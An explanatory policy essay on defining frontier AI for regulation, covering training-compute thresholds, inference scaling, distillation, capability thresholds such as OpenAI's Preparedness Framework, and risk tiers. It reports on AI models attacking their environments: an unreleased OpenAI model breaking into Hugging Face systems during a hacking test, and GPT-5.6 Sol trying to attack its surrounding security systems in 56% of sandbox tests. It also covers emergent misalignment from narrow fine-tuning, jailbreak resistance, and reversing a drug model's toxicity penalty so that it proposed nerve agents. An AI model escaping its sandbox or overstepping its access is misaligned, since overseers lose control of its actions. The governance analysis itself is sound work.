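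However, when a developer fixes a fault in a general-purpose model, the fix does not reach every copy or product. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone who downloaded the faulty version can keep using it. Companies that build on a model can also introduce new faults. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original almost never did. Even a perfect inspection of the original would not have found this problem, so companies that substantially retrain a model need duties too.

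### Why generality may make a model a poor target

Wang and colleagues think that earlier AI rules were workable because the uses they covered raised similar problems, and that the uses of a general-purpose model do not. Software that makes decisions about people in hiring, lending or housing may be unfair, and the people it rejects may not know why, so one set of rules can address all three. A general-purpose model may also write children's stories, where the concern is unsuitable content, or draft legal documents, where it may invent cases or leak a client's secrets. These uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size. Wang and colleagues argue that rules based on those features are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

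Generality also makes testing harder. An evaluator of a hiring tool knows what the tool should do and what kind of data it will receive, and another evaluator can repeat the test. Evaluators of a general-purpose model instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that look little like the work people give the model. Results also change with the model's instructions and any further training. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise California's vetoed SB 1047 for requiring developers to judge, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm. They think the answer depends too much on the users and organisations around the model.

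They also warn that rules about technology encourage evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which alter plants at random and may be no safer. An AI developer might similarly split up a general model and sell it as a set of narrow ones. The EU's definition offers some protection against this because it applies however the developer puts the model on the market.

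The case against model-level rules is strongest for harms that depend on the setting in which a model is used. Testing a model on its own cannot establish whether a particular retailer will reject qualified women, because that depends on the retailer's instructions, its applicants and what its managers do with the model's ranking of them. The case is weaker for most of the risks that the Code of Practice singles out. Whether a model gives competent help with a weapon depends partly on tools and safeguards, but much depends on what the model learned in training, which its developer can investigate before release.

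Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They would allow rules about the technology itself where other rules are impractical, the harm is severe and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They think rules against catastrophic risks may qualify, as may a requirement that image generators block intimate pictures of real people. But even for biological weapons, they would look beyond AI developers. An attacker also needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for dangerous biological material and license the researchers who handle it.

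### Narrow systems can be dangerous too

Wang and colleagues write that general-purpose AI presents a risk of catastrophe that task-specific AI does not. Specialised scientific models are the best test of that claim, and they are evidence against it.

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a clear early example of how a narrow AI system could be misused. A small American company used AI software to design drugs. The software could not hold a conversation or write an email, and it normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic. The researchers reversed that preference, and in less than six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so the experiment did not establish that the new molecules would work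 or that anyone could easily produce them.

Biological design models work on DNA or proteins, and models trained on genomes can design working viruses. In *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (2025), King and colleagues used models called Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, and Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its original training data.

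In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues tested a safeguard outside the AI model, the software that companies making DNA to order use to spot requests for dangerous sequences. They used specialised protein-design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, and the software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to remain harmful. This supports the proposal to regulate DNA suppliers as well as AI developers, although the updated software still missed about 3% of those versions and some suppliers do not screen orders.

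A defender of the claim could reply that Evo is general within biology. It learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text, and researchers can adapt it to many biological tasks. Experts disagree about AlphaFold for the same reason. But if a model counts as general because it does many things within one science, the term no longer distinguishes chatbots from specialist tools.

Generality seems to widen access. A specialised design tool is most useful to someone who already understands the science and has a laboratory, and it could make that expert's weapon more harmful. A chatbot can explain the basics, interpret a failed experiment and suggest what to try next, all in plain language, so it may help many more people get started. Wang and colleagues distinguish these two effects and observe that each calls for its own trade-off between security and research.

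The EU's strictest rules could miss a specialised model. A model that generates only DNA sequences does not meet the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model, and the systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include biological design, and the Act exempts AI that serves only scientific research. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than the one for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a rule applies whether or not a model is general, but regulators have to know in advance which sciences to name.

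## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

President Biden's reporting rule applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the EU also uses a training compute threshold to presume that certain general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for risk because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and they expect the most capable models to be the most dangerous.

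Much of the evidence for this comes from "scaling laws", the regular fall in models' text-prediction errors as developers train them with more computation and data. These laws let a company roughly forecast how well a model will predict text before paying to train it. Forecasts of particular skills are less reliable, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that models occasionally show abilities that nobody predicted.

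### Why lawmakers chose compute

Officials can't test a model before it exists, but a company has to reserve thousands of chips before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the main training run that its model will cross the EU's compute threshold. The AI Act then gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice gives officials time to prepare, but it contains little about the model's dangers because the developer hasn't trained it yet.

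Training runs that use more compute also cost more. According to *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, a run of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of dollars, so a university laboratory is unlikely to cross that threshold by accident. Cloud companies can help check a developer's compute figure without seeing its code or data, because they know how many chips the developer rented and for how long.

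A numerical threshold also leaves less room for argument than a description of capabilities. Another definition in Biden's order covered models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", and a developer and an official could disagree about whether a model fits that description. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that a compute threshold makes a law easier to obey and enforce because a developer can determine with high certainty whether its model exceeds the threshold.

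### Two ways to calculate it

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute C, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model processes in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes roughly twice as much computation, or four more operations, for a total of six.

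Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

Its larger relative, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and saw about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The smaller model's training compute is 63% of the EU's threshold of 10^25, and would have crossed it if Meta had used about 24 trillion tokens. The larger model's is almost four times the EU threshold but less than two-fifths of the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula should be the number of parameters used per token.

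The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that for 95 days, the total was about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both calculations, since a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false report.

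The table also includes Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. As of September 2026, Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch AI knew of.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6.4 | 0.64 |
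| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 50 | 5 |

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Biden's October 2023 executive order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had yet crossed that threshold.

California's legislators used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047 but changed the conditions attached to it. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would have kept efficient newer models within the bill. The final version replaced that clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The minimum would have made no difference at first, because a training run of 10^26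 operations already cost more than $100 million. But as computing got cheaper, it would have exempted large models from the bill.

Neither the order nor the bill is in force, but legislators still use their threshold of 10^26 operations. Maldonado lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives. All four use the threshold, although California reserves its strictest rules for developers with high revenue. She finds "no strong technical basis" for the definitions.

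The EU's legislators chose a threshold ten times lower. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained at that scale, and Erben and colleagues think the legislators probably wanted to cover models that matched the best of the time. A provider can contest the EU's presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, it treats the model as having posed systemic risk from the moment the model met the conditions. The US state laws don't allow such a rebuttal, so the compute threshold largely determines which models they cover.

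Researchers who design international agreements disagree even more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a specified limit. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Some of the disagreement reflects different aims, since a treaty meant to halt progress needs a lower limit than one meant to supervise it.

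### How many models cross the lines

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as developers spend more and chips improve. In 2025, Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's records of notable models from 2017 to 2023 to project how future releases would be distributed by training compute, then counted the releases above each threshold. Their median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

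Epoch AI's published list of models above the EU's compute threshold only covers releases up to the middle of 2025. It contains 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. The forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 would require developers to release about three a month from then on, compared with about two a month in 2024. That isn't much of an acceleration, and the forecast may prove low. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

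For the higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Growth at a steady rate between those dates would give roughly 120 at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval. Epoch's projections for 2030 range from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if AI proves highly profitable and many companies compete.

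Epoch counts a model and its later refinements as one. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, for example, so Epoch lists them as a single model. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models. Epoch also leaves out models that never become public.

These counts also show how hard it is for outsiders to measure compute. Epoch rated only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. For many of the others, it estimated compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold although the true figure is below it. The developer knows the true figure, but regulators mostly have to trust what it reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical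 way to check reported compute or detect unreported training runs.

### Capability from inference compute

A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it use more compute on each request. A reasoning model may write out a long chain of intermediate steps, or make many attempts and pick the best one. No threshold in force counts this inference compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute. Earlier research suggested that ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more computation in the main training run. Working in powers of ten, Ord multiplies the increase in inference by 0.7 and adds it to the training compute:

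effective power of ten = power of ten in training + 0.7 × power of ten of extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and then lets it use 10,000 times (10^4) as much inference. The rule gives an equivalent training compute of 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or 10^26.8, which Ord rounds to 10^27. On suitable tasks, the model therefore performs like one trained with 10^27 operations, even though its training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presumption and a hundredth of the threshold in US state laws. The research behind the rule is imprecise, so the equivalent could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 operations.

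Ord acknowledges that the example has limits. Many methods stop helping after a certain point, however much inference a user pays for. Extra inference helps most with tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one with 10,000 times the inference costs $100, so few people would use it for everyday work. But someone with a harmful purpose might need good answers to only a few questions. The technical limits are also changing, and Ord cites a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

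GPT-5 is an example of a better model from a smaller training run. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute in its main training run as the one before. According to the publication Transformer, Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was short of chips and found that training a model to reason was a more efficient way to improve it. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 was below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. GPT-5 may therefore also have been below the threshold on release, depending on how much compute OpenAI spent on refining it.

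Large training runs still matter. Transformer's sources expected them to resume once new data centres opened, and according to Epoch's figures from September 2026, training compute has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The link between training compute and capability has weakened, but a model that uses very large amounts of both training and inference compute should still beat one that relies on inference compute alone.

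### Distillation and other reuse

Companies can use existing models to build new ones. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model, and the new model can gain much of the larger one's skill at a small fraction of its cost. Developers can also remove the less useful parts of a model, enlarge an existing one, or train someone else's model further.

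If officials count only the computation used to train a distilled model, the model looks small. If they also count the computation used to train the larger model it learned from, a model that runs on a phone could cross the regulatory threshold just because it learned from a larger one. Neither count matches capability well, since a distilled model is usually more capable than its own training run would suggest but less capable than the model it learned from.

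American legislators have tried to regulate the reuse of models and then retreated. New York's RAISE Act at first applied to distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them from its scope. The final text of SB 1047 applied to a company that further trained a covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Most retraining is far smaller. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o behave worse by training it on 6,000 examples, which would have fallen far below that threshold.

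### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2026 model would be as capable as the 2023 one but fall outside the American laws.

As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more ordinary models exceed a fixed training-compute threshold. The threshold can then cover dozens of models that are well behind the leaders while missing an efficient model with a dangerous skill.

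How legislators should adjust a compute threshold depends on its purpose. They should lower it as algorithms improve if they want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, but raise it as training runs grow if they want to watch only the few models at the frontier. Erben and colleagues add two reasons for raising it: regulators can examine only a limited number of models, and society may learn to defend itself against abilities that were once alarming.

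The time available for learning may be short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. More efficient training, distillation and larger budgets could each have helped narrow the gap.

### What counts as training

Article 51 of the AI Act sets a threshold for the "cumulative" compute used to train a model but does not specify what that includes. This mattered less when nearly all the compute went into one long training run on internet text. Developers now also use models to generate training data. If a company generates ten solutions to each mathematics problem and trains only on the best one, someone must decide whether the compute used to generate the other nine counts toward the threshold.

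Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is an older example of the same difficulty. According to Ord, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through many possible moves at each turn. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network. Playing a game is inference, but here the games were also the training data. A definition of training compute that counts only the calculations that adjust the weights would leave out the search that produced the improvement.

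Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to a deployed model's weights, with exceptions listed in the rules. They acknowledge that any definition gives developers a reason to choose methods that fall just outside it. They report that there is no standard way to measure compute across different designs, and that frequent updates make it hard to say when an old model has become a new one. Companies that make reasoning models, other than DeepSeek, had shared few details about their training, so much of this advice rests on limited data and informal conversations with staff.

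*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a more general weakness of compute thresholds, which use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Each proxy adds error, and once a law applies only above a threshold, companies have a reason to keep their compute figures below it.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue only that training compute is currently the best metric for deciding which general-purpose models deserve "regulatory oversight and further scrutiny". On this view, a threshold works like a cheap medical screening test. It picks out the models that need a proper examination, and the results of that examination determine what to do. Heim also worked on the report for the Joint Research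 Centre, which recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, criticises the thresholds for ignoring inference but still considers them a useful first screen.

The comparison with screening fits the EU's law better than the American laws, because a provider in the EU can contest a false alarm and the Commission can act on a model that the threshold misses. In California or New York, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not count as a frontier model, however capable it is. The American approach is easier to defend when the duties consist mostly of publishing plans and reporting incidents, because a false alarm burdens a developer less. However, lighter duties do not address models that fall below the threshold.

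There is also a tension within the defence. A screening test should err on the side of catching too many cases, which favours a low threshold. But crossing the EU's threshold also subjects a model to the full systemic-risk duties unless its provider successfully argues against it, which favours a high threshold. The EU could ease the tension by setting a low threshold for notifying the Commission and using a higher one, or an examination, for the demanding duties.

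### Moving the line and adding others

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, because the present one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The threshold is still 10^25 in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026.

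A compute threshold that moves by formula would not depend on officials finding time to review it. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would still be covered but Llama 3.1 405B would not. Kumar and Manning forecast that this kind of rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, few enough for a regulator to examine each one.

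But a model does not become safer by dropping out of the law's coverage. The formula relies on a figure that developers may keep secret, and one company's very large training run could free all its rivals from their duties. Companies planning a model would not know in advance whether the law would cover it. Erben and colleagues pair the formula with reviews twice a year, which would let officials correct some of these results, while SB 53 requires a reassessment only once a year. Maldonado would replace the compute threshold with a federal definition based on tested capability.

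None of this accounts for inference compute. Ord considers counting it alongside training compute, but sees a serious problem because the same model would fall above or below the threshold depending on how someone used it. He suggests that a law might instead cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers trained them to benefit from heavy inference. The rule would still depend on the model rather than on how it is used, but officials would have to judge what the extra training achieved, so the rule would lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

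A law could instead require the companies that run models for customers to identify heavy users, keep records or stop certain activity, since these companies already handle every request. Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates, and Ansari rates none of them adequate against a government that runs a model itself and wants to evade them. They are also much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

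Recording inference also raises more privacy concerns than recording training runs, because the records can include what millions of people asked rather than just the details of one company's project. It is also much harder to tell which inference requests deserve attention, because a cloud company has only a few large training customers but receives enormous numbers of small inference requests, many of them from other software.

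## Tests of capability as the trigger for stricter duties

A compute threshold can identify models that should be tested. Under a capability threshold, stricter duties depend on the test results. A company or legislature names a dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and sets the level that triggers the duties. If testers find that a model reaches that level, the developer must add safeguards, limit who can use the model or withhold it.

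A rule triggered by capability tests treats a small distilled model and a very large one alike if they can do the same harm. Testing takes far more work than adding up the operations used in training, and AI companies have more experience with it than governments do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025).

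### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it can measure the ability and describe a plausible route from it to such harm. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do using older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these conditions, and each has two thresholds. A model at the High level makes an existing kind of harm much easier to cause, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat.

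| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
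| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model against theft. If the danger is biological, chemical or cyber, it must also put safeguards against misuse in place before release. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

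OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that might reach a threshold, and chooses in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached it. If the results leave doubt, the company can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or assessments by outside experts. The testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker may get past refusals. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject.

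The requirements also depend partly on competitors. If another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic (2026) describes its similar document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as a voluntary framework. The version that took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026) includes risk reports and a procedure for outside reviewers to examine them.

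### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test so far on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

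OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

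The results are impressive, but the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems. The published examples are a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether these were enough.

The effect on training is harder to interpret because, at about the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of its hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes a general slowdown to both events. The slowdown included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. The September account links the pause specifically to the Hugging Face break-in. The episode is therefore weak evidence that crossing a capability threshold will by itself stop a company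 from training a model.

The finding about Astra led OpenAI to begin monitoring every use of the model with tools, which it estimates adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist "jailbreaks", requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's refusals, although OpenAI has further filters behind them. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

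OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it has described and decided that its safeguards were good enough. It was also changing the rules as it applied them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI predicted that it would update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document eleven days after the first warning about Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

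Not all of these promises are legally binding. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach but added that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could presumably drop those practices without breaking the law.

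### The EU's definition and its power to designate

Exceeding the AI Act's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which is the underlying legal test. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Maldonado cites this as an example of a definition that can adapt as the technology changes, because it contains no fixed figure.

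However, the EU's definition does not name a dangerous ability. A model released in 2029 that was exactly as good at hacking as Astra would still meet OpenAI's 2025 Critical threshold, but it would probably fall outside the EU's definition because the leading models would be far ahead of it.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its training compute is below the threshold. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act gives seven criteria for the decision:

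- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, which officials may estimate from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results in benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access;
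- the number of registered end users.

Only the fifth of these directly concerns how well the model performs. The others mostly measure its size or popularity, so the Commission could in principle designate a model of moderate ability because much of European business depends on it. It could also designate a distilled model that is dangerous despite its small training run. As Sexton points out, the California and New York laws contain no such power.

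The annex gives no weights or pass marks. This lets officials respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee, but developers cannot easily predict whether the Commission will designate their models. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. Like the rest of the systemic-risk rules, the designation power applies only to general-purpose models, so it would probably not cover a specialised DNA model.

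### Proposals for an American definition

Several American proposals would give a similar task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI already tests models, and some developers cooperate with it voluntarily. Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI to consult companies, define frontier models by the abilities that make them dangerous, and update the definition regularly. Sexton would have the federal government designate models by capability, with CAISI's help, so that developers face one national standard instead of several state ones.

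ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a more gradual change. The law would at first cover developers that have started or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would later adopt a "workable" definition based on capability, with technical help from CAISI.

None of these proposals specifies which abilities would count, how officials would test for them or what result would be too high. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted in 2025 that legislators could yet answer such questions well, since researchers disagreed about which properties of a model were dangerous and how to measure them. They also argued that one of the main purposes of regulating frontier AI is to find out what the models can do, and a law that applies only after somebody has demonstrated a danger cannot help much with discovering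 it. Many dangerous properties would also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

ARI's plan largely avoids the timing problem because it uses different triggers for different duties. The law would cover developers based on their compute and spending, so the government could examine their models before anyone has found a danger. Test results would then determine which safeguards each developer needs. Each developer would have to publish thresholds that meet federal minimum standards for five areas of risk, including cyberattacks and automated AI research. The regulator could change the technical requirements but not reduce the margin of safety.

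### From capability to expected harm

A capability test measures what a model can do, which is only part of the danger. In its tests of Astra, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated environment without its usual safeguards, gave it extremely hard hacking tasks, and watched whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it was the better hacker. A threshold based on hacking skill puts Astra in the higher tier, which is right if the concern is misuse by criminals. But these tests suggest that Sol was more dangerous if the concern is a model attacking systems without being told to.

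*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It recommends sorting AI systems by expected harm where possible. Testers would still measure capabilities, but they would also estimate how likely someone is to steal the model or defeat its safeguards, and what that person could then do. Companies know little about terrorist groups, so governments would have to supply some of the information.

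Each tier would combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In the report's example, society might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one. A model could move to a higher tier after release if, for instance, a skilled hostile group began using it or someone discovered a new jailbreak.

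These numbers are easier to find for some dangers than for others. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is promising because companies already record attacks, and AI will probably cause small incidents before large ones. Biological attacks are so rare that past cases offer little guidance. Raman and colleagues caution that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range rather than a clear threshold. Where numbers are unreliable, the Oxford report would use a set of harmful scenarios or, if those do not work either, capability thresholds. Capability may therefore remain the practical trigger for the gravest dangers for some time.

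The report adds two practical recommendations that would also improve a threshold based only on capability. One is to classify a model repeatedly. Before training, a developer would make a forecast from the planned compute and data and protect the weights accordingly. It would then test the model during and after training, after later refinements, and again if the model's abilities or the threats around it change.

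The other is a safety buffer. Suppose experts decide that a model is dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, but the test could be wrong by ten percentage points. The stricter duties should then begin at 40%, so that they still apply to a dangerous model if the test scores it too low. The report recommends larger buffers where measurement is less reliable and where the possible harm is greater.

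Once a model is in a tier, the regulator could either prescribe particular safeguards or let the developer choose any combination that reduces the risk enough. Letting developers choose would encourage them to find cheaper safeguards, but it works only if somebody can measure how much each one reduces the risk. Caputo and colleagues think prescription may be better while the science of measuring this is immature, and that some measures, such as protecting weights against theft, may be worth requiring whatever they cost. They also argue that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision now left mostly to AI companies.

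### What the tests can miss

Test results depend on how much inference compute the tester allows, including how many attempts the model gets. Imagine a model that succeeds at a certain cyberattack once in every 50 tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − 0.98^k

If a model's attack works in 2% of attempts, a tester who allows ten attempts has about an 18% chance of seeing it work, and one who allows 100 has about an 87% chance. An attacker can often tell which attempt has worked, because the target's defences fail. Two laboratories that allow different numbers of attempts could test the same model honestly and place it on opposite sides of a threshold.

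A legal threshold should therefore specify how much computation the tester must allow, based on what a likely attacker could obtain. A limit suited to a lone criminal would be too low if the concern is a well-funded state. Even results from a test with a generous limit are not final, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do.

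Tests also become less useful over time. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could show that it was very good but not how good, and part of the score might have come from flaws described in its training data. Experts need time to write new tests, so these are often small. If a model solves 10 out of 20 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. Such a wide range would require a large safety buffer.

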